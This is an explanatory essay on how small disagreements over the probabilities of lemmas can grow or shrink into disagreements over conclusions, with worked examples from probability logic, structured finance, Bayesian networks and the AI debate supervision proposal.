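# Whether small disagreements over lemmas grow into large disagreements over conclusions

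## What it means for a small disagreement to grow

Two people can nearly agree on every step of an argument and still disagree widely about its conclusion. This can happen whenever a conclusion rests on many uncertain steps, as in political forecasts, estimates of what a charity achieves, and long scientific arguments. It also matters for debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which a judge settles a large question by settling one small part of it.

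Suppose an argument has 20 steps and its conclusion is true exactly when all of them hold. The steps are independent, so finding out whether one holds gives no information about the others. A cautious reader thinks each step is 95 percent likely to hold, and a confident reader thinks each is 99 percent likely. Because the steps are independent, each reader can multiply the 20 probabilities to get the probability of the conclusion, which is about 36 percent for the cautious reader and 82 percent for the confident one. The readers differ by 4 percentage points on each step and by 46 points on the conclusion, which the cautious reader thinks is probably false and the confident reader thinks is probably true.

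Both readers have done the arithmetic correctly, and neither holds a strange view about any step. If they were discussing only step 7, they would probably not bother to argue.

### Credences, lemmas and decompositions

Philosophers call the strength of a person's belief in a claim a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the beginner's example of someone who is 80 percent confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Most philosophers in this tradition think credences should obey the rules of probability. A person's credences in a claim and its denial should therefore add up to 1, so the cautious reader, whose credence in a step is 0.95, also has a credence of 0.05 that the step fails.

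A lemma, or subclaim, is an intermediate claim on which a conclusion rests. The word comes from mathematics, where a long proof usually goes through several smaller results. A decomposition splits a claim into lemmas and gives a rule for combining the answers. Here the rule is that all 20 lemmas must hold. Other decompositions may require only one lemma to hold, or a majority.

Whether a disagreement counts as small depends on how the claim is decomposed. If someone grouped the 20 lemmas into two blocks of ten, the cautious reader's credence in each block would be about 0.60 and the confident reader's about 0.90. Their credences in the conclusion would stay at 0.36 and 0.82, but they would no longer nearly agree on every step.

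### Odds and log-odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). A credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, 0.95 to odds of 19, and 0.99 to odds of 99. The two readers are not so close on a single lemma when compared by odds, since the confident reader's odds are about five times the other's.

Odds are useful because evidence changes them by multiplication. The new odds of a theory equal the old odds times what is now called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Alan Turing explained this rule to codebreakers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a paper written during the Second World War but published only decades later.

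Turing illustrated the rule with invented statistics about a man's death. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, which is 8/3 times as probable if he died of heart failure as if he died of something else. His father died of heart failure, which multiplies the odds by 2.4, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which multiplies them by 10. If the three pieces of evidence are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, the odds become 1/4 × 8/3 × 2.4 × 10, or 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

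Some of Turing's problems involved thousands of such factors, so he worked with their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, a credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94. The scale has no upper or lower end, which makes it useful for distinguishing between claims that are nearly certain. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point of probability, but it adds 2.31 to the log-odds. This is slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds, so it takes slightly stronger evidence.

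### Three ways to measure a disagreement

The absolute gap between two people is the difference between their credences in the same claim. The ratio is the higher credence divided by the lower. The log-odds gap is the difference between their log-odds. Amplification means the gap on the conclusion is larger than the gap on any single lemma. Whether it has happened can depend on which of these three measures is used.

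In the 20-lemma argument, the disagreement grows on all three measures, but by very different amounts. The absolute gap grows more than elevenfold, while the log-odds gap grows by about a quarter.

In a second example, whether the disagreement grows depends on how it is measured. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten propositions that together support the decision and gives each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one reader gives all ten a probability of 0.5, another gives all ten 0.8, and both treat the propositions as independent, their credences that all ten hold are about 0.001 and 0.107.

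| Measure | One of 20 lemmas (0.95 and 0.99) | Conclusion (0.36 and 0.82) | One of 10 propositions (0.5 and 0.8) | Conclusion (0.001 and 0.107) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Ratio | 1.04 | 2.28 | 1.6 | 110 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.65 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 4.81 |

On the cryonics propositions, the absolute gap has shrunk to about a third of its former size, and both readers think the whole chain will probably fail. But one thinks success is 110 times as likely as the other does, and the log-odds gap has more than tripled.

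Which measure is best depends on what people will do with the conclusion. If the two cryonics readers will act only if the conclusion is more likely than not, they would make the same decision. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by a very large benefit, because a credence 110 times as high makes the option look 110 times as valuable. The ratio's drawback is that it changes when people restate a claim as its denial, while the log-odds gap stays the same. On a single lemma, the confident reader's credence of 0.99 is only 1.04 times the cautious reader's 0.95, but the cautious reader thinks failure is five times as likely as the confident reader does.

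A large disagreement over a conclusion may come from an equally large disagreement over one lemma, in which case nothing has been amplified. GiveWell points out that Hanson's calculation would be completely off if even one of the ten propositions deserved a probability of, for example, one in 100,000. Two people who differed that much about one proposition and agreed on the other nine would be far apart on the conclusion, but in relative terms no further apart than they already were on the proposition.

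### Three questions that are easy to confuse

It is mathematically possible for disagreements to grow. Two separate questions are whether real arguments have the form that makes them grow, and whether people who talk to each other can close the gap.

The 20-lemma example shows that a small disagreement can grow, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the cautious reader gives 0.95 to ten of the lemmas and 0.99 to the rest, and the other reader does the reverse. They still differ by 4 points on every lemma, but both arrive at 0.54 for the conclusion. For the disagreement to grow, the differences have to be in the same direction. Growth also depends on how the lemmas are related. If the 20 lemmas are either all true or all false, the readers' credences in the conclusion are 0.95 and 0.99. There are also general limits on growth. For example, Adams and Levine state a theorem by which the probability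 that a valid argument's conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false.

A GiveWell essay distinguishes sequence thinking, which runs "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X", from cluster thinking, in which a person looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs what each implies. Cluster thinking limits how far any one uncertain perspective can move the result, so small disagreements have less room to grow. The essay describes cluster thinking as the more common form.

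Long chains do occur, however. *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments as trees of claims, in which an error at any one of many points could undermine the whole argument. Each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, about the same 4-point gap that separates the two readers of the 20-lemma argument.

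A chain may also be long only because someone chose to split the question into many stages. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* objects to listing the stages that lead to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying, because this can make almost any event look improbable. Its example is Nate Silver's six-stage estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stages at 0.52 each give 2 percent, and six at 0.70 each give 12 percent. If the objection is right, part of the gap between two such forecasts comes from the format, and people who judged the event as a whole might be closer together. The result depends heavily on whether the forecaster asks how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have happened, since a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought at the start.

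Many real disagreements may not start small. *Why They Disagree* (2025) looks for the premises on which people with opposing views of AI risk diverge, and its analysis of existential risk covers 7,477 pairs with at least one such divergence. Finding the premise does not establish the size of the disagreement, since two people can diverge on it by a little or by a lot.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives some reason to hope that talking can resolve disagreements. It considers two parties who estimate probabilities for individual cases, such as the chance that a particular borrower will repay a loan. If they agree on how the data are distributed and make their estimates in good faith, they cannot go on disagreeing substantially about many cases. The cases on which they differ form a group, and a modest amount of data about that group shows how to improve at least one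 party's model. This works for lenders because they see many loans, but people arguing about a one-time event have no such group of cases to check.

Shared evidence can also push people apart. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue that people who update on the same evidence can fail to reach the eventual agreement normally expected of them. This can happen when they hold several connected beliefs and weigh the evidence using different background assumptions. In that case, they argue, persuasion depends on first bringing those assumptions closer together, and they find support for this in 3,051 debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

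Resolving a disagreement over one lemma may do little to narrow the disagreement over the conclusion. If the cautious reader is persuaded to raise their credence in one of the 20 lemmas from 0.95 to 0.99, their credence in the conclusion rises only from 0.36 to 0.37. The two readers would need to resolve their disagreements over most of the other lemmas before their credences in the conclusion were close.

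### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each trying to win. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debaters follow only one path through it, to a statement simple enough for the judge to check. In one example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half of the range must be wrong too. Bob says which, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

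The method depends on a wrong answer having a wrong part that someone can point to. Neither reader of the 20-lemma argument can point to one. If a judge checks one lemma and finds that it holds, as both readers expected, the gap between their conclusions only falls from 0.46 to 0.45. Irving and colleagues call this kind of case "subtle". They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated their confidence in it. The judge must then decide whether 0.95 or 0.99 is the better estimate, which may be harder than deciding whether the lemma is true. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

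More recent work makes the dependence explicit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a form of debate that works only when small variations in the probabilities of subclaims do not have a large effect on the answer. When they do, the procedure gives no answer, and the sketch acknowledges that the procedure would not be very useful if this happened often. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deliberately accepts the same limitation. Its procedure cannot tell true arguments from false ones when both are this sensitive to the probabilities of their subclaims, so it rejects both.

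## Theory: combining lemmas into a conclusion

The rule that combines lemmas largely determines how much of a disagreement over them carries through to the conclusion. If every lemma must hold, a gap of 4 percentage points on each can become 54 points on the conclusion. If a majority of the lemmas is enough, the same gap can grow to about 80 points or shrink to almost nothing.

### When every lemma must hold

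Suppose the cautious reader's credences in n independent lemmas are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and the confident reader's are q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. Each reader's credence in the conclusion is the product of their own numbers. To compare the two products, start with the cautious reader's and swap in the confident reader's credences one at a time. The first swap changes the product by (q₁ − p₁) × p₂ × … × pₙ, and the second by q₁ × (q₂ − p₂) × p₃ × … × pₙ. After n swaps, the cautious reader's product has turned into the confident reader's. Each change is the gap on one lemma multiplied by numbers no greater than 1, so it cannot be larger than that gap. Adding up the changes gives

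|q₁q₂…qₙ − p₁p₂…pₙ| ≤ |q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|.

The absolute gap on the conclusion is therefore at most the sum of the gaps on the lemmas. If one person assigns 0.95 to each of 20 lemmas and another assigns 0.99, the limit is 0.80 and the actual gap is 0.46. The actual gap is smaller because each increase of 0.04 is multiplied by the product of the other 19 credences. Raising the first credence from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.015 to the product, and raising the last, when the other 19 are already at 0.99, adds 0.033.

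The ratio between the two credences has no such limit, because each extra lemma multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

| Number of lemmas | Cautious reader | Confident reader | Absolute gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 2.08 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 5.2 | 2.62 |
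| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 62 | 4.57 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3,800 | 8.39 |

The absolute gap between the two readers' credences peaks at about 40 lemmas. Each additional lemma lowers the cautious reader's credence by 5 percent of its current value and the confident reader's by 1 percent. The gap widens as long as the cautious reader's credence falls by the larger amount, which is until the confident reader's credence is five times as high. After that, the absolute gap shrinks toward zero as both credences do, while their ratio and the log-odds gap keep growing.

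If a conclusion needs only one lemma to hold, it fails only if every lemma fails. With two independent lines of argument, the cautious reader, who gives each a 0.95 chance of holding, puts the chance that both fail at 0.0025. The confident reader, who gives each 0.99, puts it at 0.0001. The absolute gap between them shrinks from 0.04 on each lemma to 0.0024 on the conclusion, but the ratio between their probabilities of failure grows from 5 to 25. If the lemmas are long shots, the absolute gap grows instead. Someone who gives each of 20 independent lemmas a 5 percent chance thinks at least one will probably hold (0.64), while someone who gives each 1 percent thinks that probably none will (0.18 for at least one).

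The sum limit applies to any rule, provided that both people use the same rule and treat the lemmas as independent. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a physics problem, contains a short general proof, shown here for the two readers. Each lemma gets its own random number between 0 and 1. The lemma counts as true for the cautious reader if the number is below 0.95, and for the confident reader if it is below 0.99. Each lemma is then true as often as each reader expects, and the readers get different answers only when the number falls between 0.95 and 0.99, which happens 4 percent of the time. With 20 lemmas, the chance that they get different answers on any lemma is at most 20 × 0.04, or 0.80. When they get the same answer on every lemma, any shared rule gives them the same conclusion, so their credences in it cannot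 differ by more than 0.80.

The total variation distance is the largest gap that any shared rule could produce. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, notes that for independent items it must lie between the largest single gap and the sum of the gaps. He raises the lower limit to roughly the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, which is 0.18 for 20 gaps of 0.04. He also proves that limits based only on the gaps cannot be much tighter, because in the worst case the upper and lower limits must differ by a factor of about the square root of the number of items. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) likewise notes that no formula based only on the individual gaps can give the total variation distance in general, even approximately.

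How much two people can disagree over a conclusion also depends on where their credences in the lemmas lie. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) proves that when two people's credences in k independent items lie equally far above and below 0.5, with a gap of e, no shared rule for drawing a conclusion from those items can make their credences in the conclusion differ by more than e√(2k). For 20 lemmas at 0.48 and 0.52, this limit is about 0.25. At 0.95 and 0.99, the largest possible gap is 0.46, which occurs when the conclusion requires all 20 lemmas to hold. Four points is a bigger disagreement near certainty than near an even chance, as the log-odds gaps of 1.65 and 0.16 indicate.

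### What a valid argument guarantees

Multiplying credences works only if the lemmas are independent. Adams and Levine state a theorem that does not assume independence, under which a valid conclusion's uncertainty (its probability of being false) is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) lists the theorem among the main results of the philosopher Ernest Adams but credits Suppes with establishing it in 1966.

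Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to prove that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The box has length 1 and represents all the possibilities. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, represent the possibilities in which each of two premises is true. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. Both premises are true where the matches overlap, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2. Treating the pair as a single premise and adding a third extends the result to three premises, and repeating this step extends it to any number. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises all being true.

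The theorem limits disagreement about short arguments. If a valid argument has three premises, the cautious reader must give its conclusion at least 0.85 and the confident reader at least 0.97. Their credences cannot differ by more than 0.15, even if they have different ideas about how the premises are related. With 20 premises, the confident reader must still give the conclusion at least 0.80, but the cautious reader's uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem allows them any credence in the conclusion.

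Adams and Levine show that this worst case can occur when the argument needs every one of its premises. If each premise has uncertainty e, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability above zero only if the argument uses fewer than 1/e premises or has some redundancy, so that the conclusion still follows if a few premises are false. For example, if any two of three premises are enough for the conclusion, its uncertainty is at most 1.5 times that of each premise, compared with three times if it needs all three. Later work on debate uses a similar multiplier, called stability, to limit how errors grow when a claim is split into parts.

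Adams and Levine apply this to a telephone survey in which 1,000 people report that they are Democrats, and each report has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The theorem allows the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats to have an uncertainty as high as 1, but the claim that more than 900 are has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, whether or not the errors are independent. In general, if each of n premises has uncertainty e, the maximum uncertainty of the conclusion that more than a of them are true is e/(1 − a/n), or 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

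These guarantees apply only if the premises entail the conclusion. Edgington imagines someone who thinks it 90 percent likely that Mary will get a higher test mark than John, and 80 percent likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must think it at least 70 percent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the three are playing tennis, however, Mary could beat John, John could beat Sue, and Sue could still beat Mary. Two people could then agree on the first two matches and hold any views about the third. The theorem could limit their disagreement only if they added a lemma about whether the better player always wins.

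### When each claim only makes the next more probable

In many arguments, a lemma supports the next claim without being necessary for it. A reliable witness makes it more likely that a suspect was in town, but the suspect may have been there even if the witness is lying. To find the probability of the next claim, a person has to consider both cases. Let a be the probability of the next claim if the present one is true, b its probability if the present one is false, and p the person's credence in the present claim. Their credence in the next claim is then

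ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

Suppose a second person agrees about a and b but has a different credence, r, in the present claim. The two people's credences in the next claim then differ by (a − b)(p − r), so the link multiplies the absolute gap by a − b. This factor is less than 1, and the gap shrinks, unless the next claim is certain to be true when the present one is true and certain to be false when it is false. If a and b are the same at every link, n links multiply the gap by (a − b)ⁿ.

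Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, illustrate this with a line of bacteria. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not. Two people start with credences of 0.70 and 0.95 that a distant ancestor had the trait. Each generation therefore multiplies the gap between their credences by 0.95.

| Links from the ancestor | Credence starting from 0.70 | Credence starting from 0.95 | Absolute gap |
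|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.935 | 0.226 |
| 11 | 0.743 | 0.885 | 0.142 |
| 26 | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.066 |
| 51 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.018 |
| 101 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.001 |

Both credences approach 0.8, so the disagreement about the ancestor eventually makes almost no difference. The log-odds gap also shrinks, from 2.10 at the start to 0.98 after 11 links. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

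The effect bears on an old dispute between the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Hans Reichenbach. Lewis held that if each claim rested on another merely probable claim, in an endless chain, the probability of the final claim would fall to zero, because it would be the product of infinitely many numbers below 1. Reichenbach pointed out that this leaves out the term b(1 − p), the chance that a claim is true even though the claim supporting it is false. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him, but Lewis was not persuaded.

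Lewis's multiplication is correct if b is zero at every link, so that each claim is impossible without the one before. The 20-lemma argument is such a chain, so its conclusion is false if any lemma is false. If two people agree on all its links and differ only about the first lemma, the absolute gap between their credences still shrinks along the chain, but the ratio stays the same.

Fading also depends on agreement about the links. In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example, changing b, the probability of the trait when the mother lacks it, from 0.04 to 0.02 lowers the long-run probability from 0.8 to two-thirds. Two people who differ by these 2 points about b therefore end up 13 points apart, even if they agree completely about the ancestor. Because b matters only when the mother lacks the trait, their disagreement about it adds a little under 1 point to the gap in each generation once the credences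 have settled. But 95 percent of the existing gap also passes to the next generation, so the gap grows until the 5 percent that fades equals the amount added, which happens at 13 points.

A gap also doesn't always fade away along a chain whose links everyone agrees on. If the links get closer to strict entailment the further they are from the conclusion, the product of their a − b values may not shrink to zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example in which it approaches one-half, so about half of any initial disagreement survives however long the chain is. In practice, most of a disagreement about an argument's starting point survives if the steps are near-certain, but it shrinks faster if they rest on weaker evidence.

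### Majorities and other thresholds

The rule that more than half the lemmas must hold can have either effect. Suppose there are 1,001 independent lemmas, and one person gives each a probability of 0.48 while another gives each 0.52. The first expects about 480 of them to be true and the second about 521. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 in either direction, so the first person thinks it will probably fall short of the 501 needed for a majority, and the second thinks it will probably reach 501. Their credences in the conclusion are about 0.10 and 0.90, so a gap of 4 percentage points on each lemma becomes a gap of about 80 points on the conclusion.

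If the same two people held credences of 0.60 and 0.64 instead, they would expect about 601 and 641 true lemmas. Both totals are so far above the 501 needed for a majority that each person would put the chance of falling short at less than one in a billion. The gap on each lemma is still 4 points, but the absolute gap on the conclusion is almost zero.

Close to the threshold, a majority rule multiplies a very small gap by about 0.8 times the square root of the number of lemmas. For 1,001 lemmas, that is a factor of about 25, far less than the 1,001 that the sum limit allows. The errors partly cancel, because one lemma that unexpectedly fails can offset another that unexpectedly holds.

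The same arithmetic underlies a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about groups that decide between two options by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if the voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the group becomes more reliable as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is instead slightly more likely to be wrong, a large group is almost certainly wrong. So if one person puts each voter's reliability at 0.52 and another puts it at 0.48, their predictions about the group move further apart as it grows, until one is nearly certain that the group will be right and the other is nearly certain that it will be wrong.

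If only 11 of the original 20 lemmas must hold, both readers are practically certain of the conclusion, and the absolute gap between them is negligible. But their disagreement has grown on other measures. The cautious reader puts the chance of failure at about one in 90 million, which is nearly seven million times the confident reader's figure, and the log-odds gap has risen from 1.65 on each lemma to 15.7 on the conclusion. This would not matter to most people, but it would matter to someone selling insurance against the failure.

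Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks sold securities whose safety depended on thresholds like these. The blog post *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) works through an example from a book by Robert Pozen. A security is backed by 100 independent mortgages and pays out unless ten or more of them default. If each mortgage has a 5 percent chance of default, the security has a 2.8 percent chance of failing. A bank then combines 100 such securities into a new one, which pays out unless ten or more of them fail. The new security has only a 0.05 percent chance of failing.

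If the true chance that a mortgage defaults is 6 percent, however, the first security fails 7.8 percent of the time and the second 24.7 percent of the time. A gap of 1 percentage point on each mortgage has become a gap of 5 points and then of nearly 25. At the second stage, an analyst who believes the 5 percent figure expects about three failures in 100, well below the ten that would make the second security fail, while one who believes the 6 percent figure expects about eight, close enough that bad luck could bring the total to ten.

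Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, find similar sensitivity in a simulation that does not assume full independence. They create 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. They package the pools into securities, then package those securities again. One of the resulting securities is rated AAA, the top rating. When they raise the chance of default to 7.5 percent, its rating falls to the BBB range, and at 10 percent it loses half its expected payoff.

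### Agreement on every lemma is not enough

Two people can disagree about a conclusion even if they have the same credence in every lemma. Suppose both give each of the 20 lemmas 0.95, and imagine 20 equally likely scenarios. One person thinks that exactly one lemma fails in each scenario, a different one each time. Each lemma then holds in 19 of the 20 scenarios, but all 20 never hold in the same scenario, so this person's credence in the conclusion is 0. The other person thinks that all 20 lemmas fail in one scenario and hold in the other 19, which gives a credence of 0.95. Any credence between these two is also possible, depending on how the lemmas are related. If they are independent, for example, the credence is 0.36.

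The upper limit is the credence in the least likely lemma, since the conclusion cannot be more probable than any lemma it requires. The lower limit comes from Adams's theorem. If each lemma has a credence of 0.95, the range is 0.90 to 0.95 for two lemmas, 0.75 to 0.95 for five, and 0.50 to 0.95 for ten. *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies this widening in several standard forms of argument, where adding premises of known probability makes the conclusion's probability less precise.

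The extreme cases are artificial, but ordinary disagreements about dependence can also have large effects. Suppose one reader treats the 20 lemmas as independent, while another thinks they all rely on the same dataset, which is 95 percent likely to be sound. If it is sound, each lemma has a 0.99 chance of holding, independently of the others. If it is not, each has only a 0.19 chance. The second reader's credence in any one lemma is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19, which is 0.95, the same as the first reader's. But the second reader's credence that all 20 hold is 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the first. The two readers agree on every individual lemma, yet the gap between them on the conclusion is nearly as large as the one between the cautious and the confident reader.

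Believing that lemmas are true or false together makes a person more confident that all of them hold, but it can make them less confident in a conclusion that would still hold if some were false. In Adams and Levine's two-out-of-three case, where each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion's uncertainty is 0.028 if the premises are independent and can be as high as 0.15 if they are not. They call some arguments "deceptively deductive" because the conclusion follows logically from the premises but is probable only if the errors are independent, which is an empirical matter. Someone who gives each of 1,001 lemmas a probability of 0.52 could consistently give the claim that a majority are true any probability from about 0.04 to 1. Condorcet's theorem avoids this range by assuming that voters are independent, an assumption that *Jury Theorems* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same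 title) calls "highly problematic".

Coval and colleagues show how much this can matter with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A security that fails only if both bonds default has a 1 percent chance of failing if the defaults are independent, but a 10 percent chance if the bonds always default together. In a larger simulation, they kept each bond's chance of default at 5 percent and raised only the correlation between defaults within each pool, from 20 to 60 percent. The rating of a security backed by other securities from these pools fell from AAA to C, and its expected payoff fell by a quarter. Two analysts who agreed on every bond's chance of default but assumed different correlations could therefore have rated the same security AAA and C.

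One way to reveal such a disagreement is to ask how likely each lemma is if all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these answers gives the probability that all the lemmas hold, whether or not they are independent. Both readers would give each of the 20 lemmas a probability of 0.95 if asked about it separately. When asked to assume that the earlier lemmas hold, the reader who treats them as independent still answers 0.95 every time. The reader who is worried about the dataset answers 0.95 for the first lemma, 0.982 for the second and 0.988 for the third, and then approaches 0.99, because each lemma that holds is further evidence that the dataset is sound. The two readers now differ by about 3 or 4 percentage points on every lemma after the first, and the sum limit applies to these gaps.

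## Theory: updating on evidence when models differ slightly

New evidence sometimes settles a disagreement about a conclusion, but it can also widen one. It can turn a difference of one percentage point into a difference of 17, and if two people interpret it slightly differently, enough of it can leave them nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

### When people agree on the strength of the evidence

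Suppose one geologist thinks there is a 1 percent chance of oil under a site and another thinks there is a 2 percent chance. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 49. A survey then gives a result that both agree is 99 times as likely if there is oil as if there is none. By Bayes' rule, each geologist multiplies their odds by 99. Their odds become 1 to 1 and about 2 to 1, or probabilities of 50 percent and about 67 percent. The absolute gap between them has grown from 1 percentage point to about 17.

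The log-odds gap has not changed. One geologist's odds were about twice the other's before the survey and still are, because multiplying both odds by the same amount doesn't change their ratio. This is true however strong the evidence is, provided both people agree on its strength. The disagreement was hard to see before the survey, when both thought oil was very unlikely.

More evidence can hide the disagreement again. If another independent survey gives an equally strong result, the odds rise to 99 to 1 and 200 to 1, and the credences to 0.990 and 0.995. The absolute gap is then only half a percentage point. The gap is widest when the two credences lie on either side of 0.5, which is also when people are most likely to make different decisions.

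### A limit on disagreements over one number

In practice, people also disagree about the numbers that determine how strong the evidence is. A convenient way to study this is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims joined by arrows. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of truth values of the claims that point to it. The numbers in these tables are the network's parameters. A query is a request for the probability of a claim given the evidence.

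Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, prove that changing one parameter of a true-or-false claim in a Bayesian network cannot move the log-odds of any query by more than it moves the log-odds of the parameter itself. This limit holds for any network structure and any evidence. So if two people disagree about only one such parameter, their disagreement about any query, measured in log-odds, cannot be larger than their disagreement about the parameter.

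The absolute gap can still grow a great deal. Chan and Darwiche use a network about a building where either a fire or tampering can set off the alarm. Given a report that people are leaving and no sign of smoke, the probability of tampering is 0.50. Raising the starting probability of tampering from 0.02 to about 0.036 would increase this to 0.65, as would lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. Either way, a change of less than 2 percentage points in one number moves the answer by 15 points. In log-odds, the answer moves by 0.62, while the starting probability of tampering moves by 0.62 and the probability of a false report by 0.76, so both changes are within the limit.

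Most parameters have much less influence than the limit allows. If there is smoke but no report, the same network gives fire a probability of 0.25. Raising the starting probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 increases that to 0.5. The starting probability of tampering would have to rise from 0.02 to 0.80 to have the same effect.

Parameters close to 0 or 1 need the most care. Suppose a witness who is right 999 times in 1,000 reports an unlikely event. Before the report, one listener thought the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another thought 1 in 10,000. After it, their credences are 0.50 and 0.09. The gap between them has grown from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 41 points, although in log-odds it is still 2.3. Chan and Darwiche consider an extreme case of this form, in which the listener lowers a tiny starting probability to exactly zero. The credence after the report then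 falls from 0.5 to 0, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero.

Answers close to 0 or 1, however, are fairly stable in absolute terms. If a query has a probability of 0.9, a parameter can move by up to 0.46 in log-odds without changing the answer by more than 5 percentage points. For a query at 0.6, the limit is only about 0.20. Chan and Darwiche think this partly explains why answers were so robust in earlier experiments that perturbed the parameters of diagnostic networks.

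The limit covers one parameter at a time. If two people disagree about many parameters, replacing one person's numbers with the other's one at a time shows that the log-odds gap on the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the log-odds gaps on the parameters. This is similar to the limit for absolute gaps. For the 20-lemma argument, the sum is 33, far above the actual gap of 2.08.

In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) extend their method to several parameters at once. They look for the combination of changes that would produce a desired answer while disturbing the network's other probabilities as little as possible. When two people reach different conclusions, such a method could show how little they would need to disagree about each number to produce that difference.

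### When people read the evidence differently

Small disagreements can add up in full when people disagree separately about each piece of evidence. For example, two investigators might read a file of 50 documents to decide whether a company knew about a defect. Both start with even odds. One thinks each document is 1.1 times as probable if the company knew as if it did not. The other puts this ratio at 1/1.1, which makes each document equally weak evidence that the company did not know. Both treat the documents as independent of each other, whether or not the company knew.

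| Documents read | Credence of the investigator who uses 1.1 | Credence of the investigator who uses 1/1.1 | Absolute gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.91 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 4.77 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9.53 |

By the end, one investigator puts the odds at about 117 to 1 that the company knew, and the other puts them at about 117 to 1 that it did not. Yet they disagreed by only about 5 percentage points over what any single document showed on its own.

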